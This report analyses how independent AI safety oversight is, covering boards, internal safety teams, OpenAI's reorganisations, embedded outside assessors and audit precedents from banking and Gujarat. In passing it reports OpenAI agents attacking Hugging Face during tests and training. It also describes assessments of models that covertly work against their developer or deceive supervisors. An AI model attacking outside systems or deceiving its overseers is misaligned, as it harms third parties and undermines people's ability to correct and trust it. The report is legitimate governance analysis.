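A long record without vetoes can provide some evidence about a board's independence, because deterrence is rarely perfect. If management misjudges how strict an independent board is in one release out of twenty, and the board vetoes each such release, the chance of seeing no vetoes in ten releases is 60 percent (0.95¹⁰), compared with 100 percent for a submissive board. An observer who initially thought the two kinds of board equally likely should put the chance that the board is independent at 37 percent after ten releases without a veto, and at about 4 percent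 after sixty.

But a board that shares management's standards could go sixty releases without a veto, and this calculation would make it look submissive even though it would have acted if necessary. Leading developers also change their models, managers and board members so often that they may never make sixty comparable decisions.

Better evidence comes from what happens before the vote. Records of models that management changed or withdrew after the board raised questions would suggest that the board deters unsafe releases, especially if the change was costly and a competitor was close behind. Minutes that show members asking for more tests would at least be evidence that the board doesn't simply defer to management. Comparing a company's behaviour before and after its board gained a veto would also help. In May 2024 OpenAI's committee could only make recommendations, and by October 2025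 it could require a halt. But OpenAI's models also became more capable in that time and its competitors stronger, so a change in its caution might have had other causes.

Kolter's testimony is useful for this reason. If management wanted to release the two models on time and the committee's requests delayed them, the committee was not simply deferring to management. To check this, it would be enough to know the dates of the requests, the safety problems that prompted them and the planned release dates. OpenAI could probably publish these without revealing much about its technology.

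The trust's power to remove directors raises the same problem. It may have gone unused because the directors do their job well, because they know the trustees are watching, or because the trustees would never confront the founders. Deterrence seems less likely here than at OpenAI, since the founders and employees can overrule the trust and both sides know it. A threat is also less credible if carrying it out would do too much damage. After 2023, any board that considers dismissing a popular chief executive has to expect that staff may leave too, so a threat to delay one model may be easier to believe than a threat to dismiss the chief executive.

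## How independent are the safety teams inside AI developers?

Safety teams inside AI developers have little or no formal protection from the managers they advise. At OpenAI, for example, company leaders choose the group that advises them on severe risks, and they can make decisions without consulting it. Studies of banks suggest that risk managers with high standing in their company can reduce risk, although appointing one may achieve little by itself.

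A legal document establishes a board committee or trust, but managers can form, merge or close an internal safety team without amending one. The team usually has no charter, so its standing depends on whom its head reports to, what resources it gets, which decisions need its approval, and what role it has in the company's safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists internal and external oversight among the features these frameworks share, but developers write the frameworks themselves and can rewrite them.

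A safety team may also be unable to enforce a promise of resources. In 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and pledged it 20 percent of the company's computing power, according to The Next Web. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The team had no obvious way to enforce the pledge.

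### Who advises, who decides and who can overrule

The three leading developers have given their internal reviewers quite different powers. The table describes the frameworks they published in the first half of 2025:

| | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | Board of directors |
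| Anthropic | Staff who assess the model, with internal and outside reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board of directors, through its general powers |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who test the model and draft a response plan | One or more review councils | Not specified |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each model the framework covers and recommends whether to release it and with what safeguards. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members for one year at a time and picks the chair, who settles the group's decisions. Leadership makes the final choice, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also act without the group's participation, so members can't delay a release by withholding their advice. The group's role in amending the framework is also advisory.

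OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. This makes it harder for management to overrule the group without employees noticing, but outsiders would still not know how often that happens. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving auditors access to governance records and interviews with staff, which would let them count those cases.

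The group would score close to zero on the 1992 central bank scales. One-year terms, appointment by the executive and an unconditional power to proceed without the group each score 0. The framework has no rule on dismissal, so it would score 1.00 on that item, raising the mean to 0.25. That 1.00 would be a mistake, because California employers can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason.

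OpenAI has since extended safety reviews to earlier stages. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and another before it reached customers. These reviews could catch dangers that a check before release would miss, such as models attacking outside systems during tests. But OpenAI's determinations only "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so the group might not see all of them. The rules may change again, since OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*).

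Under the 2025 edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since rewritten, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer had more power than OpenAI's group. The officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before acting on a decision to proceed. If the officer and the chief executive both had to agree, the officer had a veto, but the policy set out no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them.

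Jared Kaplan, who became the officer in 2024, co-founded Anthropic and is its chief science officer. A chief executive would find it much harder to ignore or dismiss him than an ordinary employee. But he also helps lead the research he is supposed to check, and as a founder he has a large financial stake in the company. Senior people in a company often have this kind of conflict of interest.

Google DeepMind relied on committees of senior staff. Under the February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, "appropriate" governance bodies had to approve a response plan when a model came close to a dangerous level of capability. The framework's examples included the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council. The company has said that its co-founder Shane Legg leads the first and its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, co-chairs the second.

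A council that must approve a plan has more power than one that only advises, and several executives are harder to pressure than a single one. But these councils are still mostly managers checking other managers, and the word "appropriate" lets the company choose which council reviews a model.

### How OpenAI reorganised its teams

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, after the team's co-leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, left. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", The Next Web reports. Later that year, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the number of staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had fallen from about 30 to 16. Kokotajlo had resigned over the company's approach to safety, which is a reason for some caution about his estimate. OpenAI did not respond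 to Fortune's request for comment.

Two more OpenAI teams later closed. According to Fortune (2024), the AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned, and some of its work passed to the company's new chief economist. *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026) reported that OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months, and moved the members to other divisions.

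The largest change came in July 2026, when Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*, OpenAI put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, its head of alignment, and expanded her role to vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, became interim head of safety systems.

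The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that both accounts describe much the same arrangement, in which senior staff in different teams handle biological risk, cyber risk and so on. There were no apparent job losses, but Constantin thinks no single team now has an overview of all the risks. OpenAI replied that the people in charge of each subject all report to Jain, so she may have that overview.

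These changes can quickly make a framework misleading. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* listed the Head of Safety Systems and the Head of Preparedness among the officials who could propose changes to it. Within three months, Heidecke had left and OpenAI was disputing whether the Preparedness team still existed. Someone scoring the document in August could have given it credit for including two separate safety leaders without knowing how much influence either still had.

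Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists several other departures from safety and ethics roles that summer, including Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams. People leave for many reasons, so the list doesn't prove that managers punished anyone. Still, a new safety head needs time to learn the company and win allies, so frequent changes probably make it easier for other executives to get their way.

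### Should safety be part of research?

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the merger of safety and research by saying it would involve safety staff much earlier in decisions about model development, product design and launches, according to Yeniçağ. By the time a reviewer sees a finished model, the company has already paid to train it, and a serious fault may be expensive to fix. A safety researcher who takes part in training might prevent the fault. Chen also noted in his memo to staff that release cycles had become much shorter, which leaves less time for a review at the end.

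OpenAI's behaviour in August gives the argument some support. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that the company tightened its requirements for training, and that Glaese said people could not proceed with their workloads until they met the new standard. An executive in charge of both functions can impose such a delay without persuading another department. But this happened after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, an AI company, and while the chief scientist was publicly calling for urgent action, so it provides little evidence of what Glaese could do if Chen opposed her.

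*The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a newsletter article, objects that the safety teams report to Glaese and she reports to Chen, who runs research. If the safety staff wanted another month of tests and the research staff wanted to start the next training run, separate heads could each take their case to the chief executive, and the board might learn of the dispute. A joint head could settle it and pass on a single recommendation. That decision may be right, but the chief executive and the board may never hear the argument against it.

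Safety teams build safeguards and judge whether those safeguards are good enough. The first job is easier alongside the people who train the model, but the second needs someone who isn't responsible for the training schedule. A company could therefore keep most of its safety staff in research and have a smaller group of reviewers report directly to the board. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could serve as that group if the board, rather than management, chose its members.

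### Chief risk officers in the financial crisis

Banks have had the same argument about their chief risk officers, who watch how much the bank could lose on its loans and trades. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested whether a risk officer's standing made a difference. They built a risk management index from public filings by more than 70 large American bank holding companies. These are its main ingredients:

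- whether the bank has a chief risk officer
- whether that person is an executive officer
- whether that person is among the five best-paid executives
- the risk officer's pay as a share of the chief executive's
- whether the independent directors on the board's risk committee include someone with banking experience
- whether that committee meets more often than is usual at other banks

If a risk officer earned $2 million and the chief executive $8 million, the pay ratio would be 0.25. Ellul and Yerramilli combined the items into an index using principal component analysis, which sets the weights so that the index captures as much of the items' shared variation as possible. Like Hanretty and Koop's model for regulators, this method derives the weights from the data.

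Banks with higher scores on the index before the crisis had fewer bad loans, higher profits, better stock returns and less tail risk during it. Ellul and Yerramilli measured tail risk as the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year, or about 12 days. Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, higher scores were also followed by lower tail risk the next year.

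Using the earlier score helps rule out the possibility that banks changed their risk management in response to that year's losses. It doesn't rule out a difference in culture, because a cautious board might promote its risk officer and also avoid risky mortgages, and avoiding those mortgages could explain the result on its own. The index also combines the officer's standing with the quality of the board committee, so a high score doesn't establish which of them helped.

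Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board had better stock returns and return on equity during the crisis than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. The same doubt about culture applies, but this is the closest evidence available on whether it matters whom a safety head reports to. At OpenAI, at least two executives stand between the head of safety systems and the chief executive.

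In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Pernell, Jung and Dobbin followed 157 large American banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that banks which appointed a chief risk officer went on to hold more of the new and complex derivatives that later caused trouble. The researchers suggest that the officers saw derivatives as a way to raise profits, and that other managers policed themselves less once someone else was responsible for risk.

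These findings are compatible if creating the post does little or even backfires, while giving its holder rank, pay and access to the board helps. Appointing a head of safety at an AI developer may backfire in the same way, since researchers could assume the safety team will catch any problem and take fewer precautions.

Bank regulators have since written some of this standing into law. The Federal Reserve requires the chief risk officer of a large bank to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. In the EU, a bank may not remove its head of risk management without prior approval from the board in its supervisory role. AI developers could easily give the same protection to employees such as a Responsible Scaling Officer or the chair of a safety advisory group.

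### Internal audit as a separate check

An internal audit team checks whether the company's other controls work. The Institute of Internal Auditors promotes a "three lines" model, in which the managers who take risks form the first line, the specialists who advise and challenge them form the second, and internal audit forms the third. At an AI developer, the researchers who train a model would be in the first line and a safety team in the second. Auditors would check, for example, whether the safety team ran the tests the framework requires and whether management read the results.

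Internal auditors have a charter, which most safety teams lack. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards, the board approves this written statement of the audit team's authority and has a say in appointing and removing the team's head. The head reports to the board on the substance of the work, even if an executive handles everyday matters such as expenses.

WorldCom, an American telephone company, shows why this second route matters. In 2002 its head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, began investigating suspicious accounting entries. The chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, to whom she also reported, asked her to delay the work. She instead took her concerns to the head of the board's audit committee, and the company soon admitted to misstating about $3.8 billion. Sullivan was behind the fraud, so a team that could report only to him would probably have failed to expose it.

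Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* that an internal audit team could find weak risk management at AI companies, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and receive reports from worried employees. He doesn't claim it would be enough. Internal auditors are still employees, few of them could judge whether a test for biological risk is any good, and they can be effective only if the board wants to hear bad news.

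### Protection for employees who report concerns

A company can discourage employees from speaking out without dismissing anyone. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing their vested shares under their exit agreements if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after the news site Vox revealed them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who had refused to sign, also told Fortune of a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI.

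California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has given some protection since January 2026 to employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers of frontier models may not retaliate against them for reporting a violation of the act, or for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The protection covers reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously, and must pass the reports to their officers and directors at least every three months.

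The remedies are fairly strong. If an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order. Lisa Cook kept her post at the Federal Reserve through similar interim protection.

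The act leaves out many people, though. Its special rules don't cover an engineer who notices a danger but has no role in managing such risks, or a safety researcher who goes to a journalist. The act also may not cover every broken company rule. It requires large developers to follow their published framework, and OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose. OpenAI (2026) calls the older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and according to the newer document the two together describe the company's practices. But OpenAI also uses the older framework for practices that go beyond what the law requires. If leadership skipped a step that appears only there, it is unclear whether the company would have violated the act, so an employee who reported it might have to base the report on the danger to the public instead of the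 broken rule.

SB 53 is therefore only a partial substitute for protection from removal. A regulator who can be dismissed only for misconduct keeps her job even if the government dislikes her decisions. A safety researcher relying on SB 53 has to show that the company acted against her because of a protected report. A warning to her own manager might count as a protected report, but a company that dislikes a whole team's advice can reorganise the team. If everyone keeps a job and a salary, any member of the team would find it hard to prove retaliation.

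## How independent are outside evaluators and review boards?

Outside evaluators are mostly free to reach their own conclusions, but AI developers control much of the evidence they use. Under OpenAI's agreements of November 2026, for example, assessors write their own reports, but the company controls what they can see. External review boards vary even more in independence. Meta's board has a protected fund and can overrule the company on individual posts, while Google closed a council on AI after nine days.

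Better rules can make auditors' reports more accurate. In an experiment in India, researchers changed who assigned, paid and checked environmental auditors. False reports fell by about 80 percent, and factories polluted less.

### OpenAI's first embedded assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman pledged to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI, after Anthropic had made a similar promise. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four embedded assessors: Apollo Research; METR, which studies what AI agents can do and how they behave; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models.

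The table summarises their work, using OpenAI's description as quoted by thezvi, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
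| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; some findings published |

Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to review, because it writes mainly for the people whose models it studies. The other three have a clearer duty to inform the public.

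### Who chooses and pays the assessor

OpenAI chose the four organisations, and each person Transluce sends needs OpenAI's approval. According to Transluce, OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable because the assessors will see valuable secrets. But a company could reject a harsh critic and cite security, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether that was the real reason.

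A developer that can choose its evaluator can get a favourable report even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose four honest evaluators each independently have a 30 percent chance of judging a doubtful model acceptable. If someone else picks one at random, the developer has a 30 percent chance of a favourable report. If the developer can find out their views first, it has a 76 percent chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of finding at least one who approves. This is why *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard terms of engagement that would stop companies from shopping for auditors.

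Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for giving each assessor different amounts of time and access. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but the differences are real. Some of them follow from the assessors' different tasks. Still, negotiating terms individually lets a developer offer better ones to an evaluator it likes.

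Past and future jobs also create ties, and an assessor who hopes to be hired or bought has a reason to be lenient. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI. Apollo has also done joint research with OpenAI. According to a press report that thezvi cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

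OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which make people wait before moving between the company and an assessor. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. The wait makes a future job at the company a weaker reward for leniency. It also shrinks an already small pool of experts, so a very long period could leave reviews to the least experienced people.

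Neither Transluce nor its staff will take money from OpenAI, although OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide devices and a workspace. This removes the most obvious financial pressure, but Transluce still depends on OpenAI for access. Someone else also has to pay the researchers' salaries, which would be difficult to sustain if every developer needed a review of every major model.

### What the assessor can see

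Transluce's staff will be able to use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. They can read many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, as well as the models' raw chains of thought, which are the reasoning text a model produces before its answer. They can ask for more during the work, and OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce writes that this access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

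Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

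The rule on approaches from other employees seems especially damaging. An employee who approaches an assessor uninvited probably knows something that the approved staff haven't mentioned, and may not want managers to know about the conversation. OpenAI told the broadcaster that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that there is a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. These measures help with ordinary technical questions, but they do little for an employee who wants to complain about the managers who would approve the statement.

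Employees have other reasons to be careful about what they tell assessors. One of the three dismissed researchers, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to Korbak and colleagues. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it dismissed the three for improperly sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. The company may have had good grounds, but an employee who isn't sure what counts as improper sharing will find it safest to say very little.

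All three researchers regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Balesni wrote that during his last week at OpenAI he saw auditors negotiating over small improvements in access and asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" OpenAI says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The pilot may be a sensible beginning and still fall short of what Altman promised.

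In October 2026, Anthropic gave a six-person METR team employee-level access, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. This makes it harder for managers to select the evidence, because the assessors can read documents without having each one approved first. Assessors who can browse may also find problems that nobody thought to ask about.

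Wide access is useful only if reviewers have time to use it. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, told the magazine that six people can't audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, and Krell replied that large banks get teams of resident examiners and rotating staff. His objection applies more strongly to OpenAI's pilots, which are about as small and offer less access.

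### Time and scope

A shortage of time limited the Hugging Face investigation. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt, from another nonprofit, at first had only two days at OpenAI. The company later invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Greenblatt later said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

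The earlier investigation involved three people over six days, or at most 18 person-days on site. Apollo's six people will have roughly 500 person-days over four months, so the new pilots are a substantial improvement. But OpenAI also decided how long the earlier investigation would last, and evaluators who run out of time can't easily tell whether another week would have changed the result.

Limits on what an assessor can examine may restrict it more than any rule about its report. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run, so even an honest report could miss a serious problem in another run. OpenAI acknowledged that this scope was narrower than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. According to thezvi, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents.

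The four November pilots also do not check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi observes. OpenAI itself had raised this question in September, when it published its priorities for outside assessors. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, those priorities included whether staff had followed the conditions in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a particular activity is safe enough.

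OpenAI and METR have described different purposes for outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm or add evidence to claims about a model's safety. Under that definition, the developer's claims largely determine what the evaluator examines. A METR proposal instead started from the worst plausible behaviour of the developer's AI agents, whether or not the developer had made any claim about it.

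A narrow assessment is still useful if readers understand how narrow it is. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends that each finding apply only within a stated boundary, such as one version of a system in one setting, and that the record list what the evaluators left out. A company could then cite Transluce's report as evidence about its alignment tests, but not about its security or management.

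### What the assessor can publish

Transluce controls the text of its report, with two important restrictions. OpenAI receives the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other nonpublic information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will give the complete report to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee.

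The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit. Some of OpenAI's worst incidents in 2026 involved agents acting during tests and training, before any customer had used them. If Transluce found that an unreleased model was deceiving its supervisors, the finding would reach the committee but not the public, so outsiders could not check whether the committee acted on it.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, the dispute goes first to a contact at OpenAI. Transluce can then take it to the company's executives and to the committee, or raise its concerns with the committee directly. This is better than an appeal that ends with the company's managers, but the committee overlaps with the company's board, so it isn't a fully independent judge.

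The assessors also have the right to tell readers about these restrictions, which partly makes up for them. Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested, what OpenAI granted or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research is allowed to explain how redactions affected its findings, and it calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights. A refusal then has a downside for the company, because readers can draw their own conclusions from it. But readers still won't learn what the missing evidence contained, so they may be unable to tell a harmless trade secret from an embarrassing failure.

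OpenAI's September principles would also give developers time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This is common practice in computer security, where publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. The delay makes less sense for findings about management. If assessors discovered that executives had skipped a required review, publishing that wouldn't help attackers, and waiting would mainly give the company time to prepare its response.

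*Key Institutional Considerations* reports that tensions over publishing findings arose soon after Anthropic and OpenAI made their pledges in September. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) concluded from the dismissals at OpenAI that AI developers alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The pilots weaken that conclusion slightly, because an assessor can now at least report that a developer withheld something.

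An evaluator may also hold back criticism for fear of not being invited again. Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. METR's second assessment likewise depends on the two sides agreeing on its scope. Even without a threat from OpenAI, a researcher who expects much better access next year may decide that a harsh sentence in this year's report isn't worth the risk.

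### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these pressures comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. A scheme that began with a court order in the 1990s required certain polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year, who measured their emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing a customer.

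Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The 240 plants in the control group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233 plants, the researchers changed the system in four ways over two years:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
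- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate meant to cover the cost of proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
- They sent other technical staff to repeat a random sample of each auditor's readings, without warning.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors in the control group reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit, which suggests that some of them chose a convenient number instead of measuring.

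Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution standard. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups, and they reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the difference wasn't simply due to better auditors taking part.

The plants responded by cutting emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group, and most of the reduction came from the plants that had polluted the most. These plants had the strongest reason to clean up, because the regulator mainly punished extreme violations and could now see who was committing them.

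The researchers introduced most of the experiment's changes together, so the results can't establish how much each contributed. Random assignment might have done little without the repeat measurements, or the repeat measurements might have been enough by themselves. A government that copied only the cheapest part couldn't count on the same result. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment for its audits in 2015.

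### What carries over to AI

Flat pay from a common pool would be the easiest part of the Gujarat audit experiment to copy. An AI evaluator who is paid the same fee whatever the result, by someone other than the developer, has less reason to soften a report. This is a much stronger safeguard than an evaluator's promise to ignore the customer's wishes, since any auditor in Gujarat could have made the same promise.

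Random assignment is harder for AI evaluators because they are less interchangeable than pollution auditors. Apollo looks for covert behaviour in models, while Goodfire studies their inner workings. If a lottery assigned specialists in biological weapons to review a company's computer security, they would be independent but lack the relevant expertise. A fund could instead choose at random among the qualified teams in each field. Some fields may now have only one or two such teams, so a lottery would add little until there were more.

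Repeat checks could work even with few evaluators. Suppose an evaluator submits many test results, five of them false, and a second team has a 20 percent chance of repeating each result. The chance that it checks at least one of the five is 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵). That may be enough to deter an evaluator whose livelihood depends on its reputation from submitting false results.

Two honest teams can disagree about a model more easily than about a chimney's emissions. One team may find a dangerous ability because it spent another month looking or gave the model better tools. To check that result, the second team would need the same version of the model and a record of how the first team ran each test. A mismatch would then be a reason to investigate, but cutting the first team's pay automatically, as the Gujarat scheme did, would be unfair.

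The Gujarat auditors also had two advantages that most AI evaluators lack. The law required the plants to submit to an audit, and the results went to a regulator that could punish them. Without a right of access, even an honest AI evaluator may see too little to report anything important, and its report may change little if nobody can act on it. The experiment supports reforming how evaluators get their work, but its effect on pollution probably depended on the regulator as well.

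### A common fund for evaluators

*Key Institutional Considerations* discusses how to separate the organisation that pays for an evaluation from the one that carries it out, without charging taxpayers. An intermediary would select qualified evaluators and pay them from a fund. The developer would no longer be the evaluator's customer, much as the plants in Gujarat were not their auditors' customers.

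A simple version of a shared evaluation fund might charge five developers $20 million each a year. A developer that disliked a report would still owe $20 million the following year, and it couldn't reward a lenient evaluator with more work. The payment would have to be compulsory for this to work, because a developer that could leave the fund would have the same power over evaluators as one that hires them directly.

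Finance offers a partial precedent. A 2002 US law required listed companies to pay a fee to support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their auditors. But each company still hires and pays its own auditor, so the law protected the inspectors' income more than the auditors'. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar body to oversee AI auditors and calls for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

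A closer precedent comes from credit ratings. After the financial crisis, the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to certain new securities, so that banks could no longer pick the agency most likely to give a good rating. The final law instead asked the securities regulator to study the idea, and the regulator did not adopt it. AI developers might resist a common fund just as strongly, particularly if they already have evaluators they trust with their secrets.

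Whoever runs the fund would also gain influence over every evaluator. If the developers appointed its managers, they could together regain the control each had given up. If a minister appointed them, the government could put pressure on evaluators. A fund therefore needs rules for appointing and dismissing its managers, and ideally a lottery that leaves them little discretion over who reviews whom.

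### How the law defines an independent assessor

American states have begun to regulate evaluators, but they differ on whether developers must use them. This table is based on the account in *Key Institutional Considerations*:

| Law | Who counts as an evaluator | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, passed September 2026 | Verification organizations that a state agency designates for "expertise, independence, and documented methods" | Nothing; evaluation is voluntary |
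| Connecticut HB 5222, passed May 2026 | Up to five organisations that the state selects for a pilot | No general duty; the pilot tests systems against state standards |
| Illinois SB 315, enacted July 2026 | Independent third parties with qualified professionals | Large frontier developers need an annual audit on catastrophic risk from 2028 |
| FRONTIER AI Act, a federal bill | Organisations licensed through the Commerce Department | Large frontier developers would need an assessment every six months |

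California's law controls who may call themselves a verification organization. Applicants must obtain the designation by 2028, and a companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. These rules should keep out obviously unqualified or dependent firms. But a developer that dislikes the designated evaluators can skip evaluation, so a strict independence standard may lead to fewer evaluations.

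Illinois, by contrast, makes audits compulsory. This gives auditors more bargaining power, since a developer needs a report from somebody. But audits were also compulsory in Gujarat, and the plants there still got the results they wanted. If large developers in Illinois can choose and pay their auditors, the state will need a way to check the auditors' work.

A definition of independence can also miss the most important ties. Suppose an evaluator owns no shares in any developer but gets 70 percent of its income from one of them. It would count as independent under a rule against owning shares, although losing that customer could ruin it. Rules on how much income comes from one source, future employment and the right to publish would be more informative than a general requirement to be independent.

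The federal bill would give the licensing power to the Commerce Department, which has already changed CAISI's leadership at short notice. Evaluators could therefore face pressure from the government as well as from developers.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to have both their own staff and qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models. They can skip the outside evaluation if a model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched for a suitable evaluator and didn't find one. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers some reason to reject evaluators as unsuitable. The AI Office can question a developer's explanation of why it didn't find a suitable evaluator.

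The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of six technology companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary and has no legal force. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presented its pilots as supporting a commitment in the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. thezvi finds that plausible, but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge of employee-like access. Because there is no agreed definition of an independent assessment, a company can meet one promise with an arrangement that falls short of another.

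### Review boards at Meta, Google and Axon

Meta's Oversight Board, which began hearing cases about users' posts in 2020, has the strongest legal protection of the well-known review boards. Meta put $130 million in an irrevocable trust to fund the board, so the company can't take the money back if it dislikes the board's decisions.

Members of Meta's Oversight Board may serve up to three three-year terms. Meta helped choose the first members, but the board now selects new ones and the trustees formally appoint them. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision about content. On the 1992 central bank scales, where 1 is the most independent, these rules score 0 for term length, 1.00 for appointment and 0.83 for dismissal.

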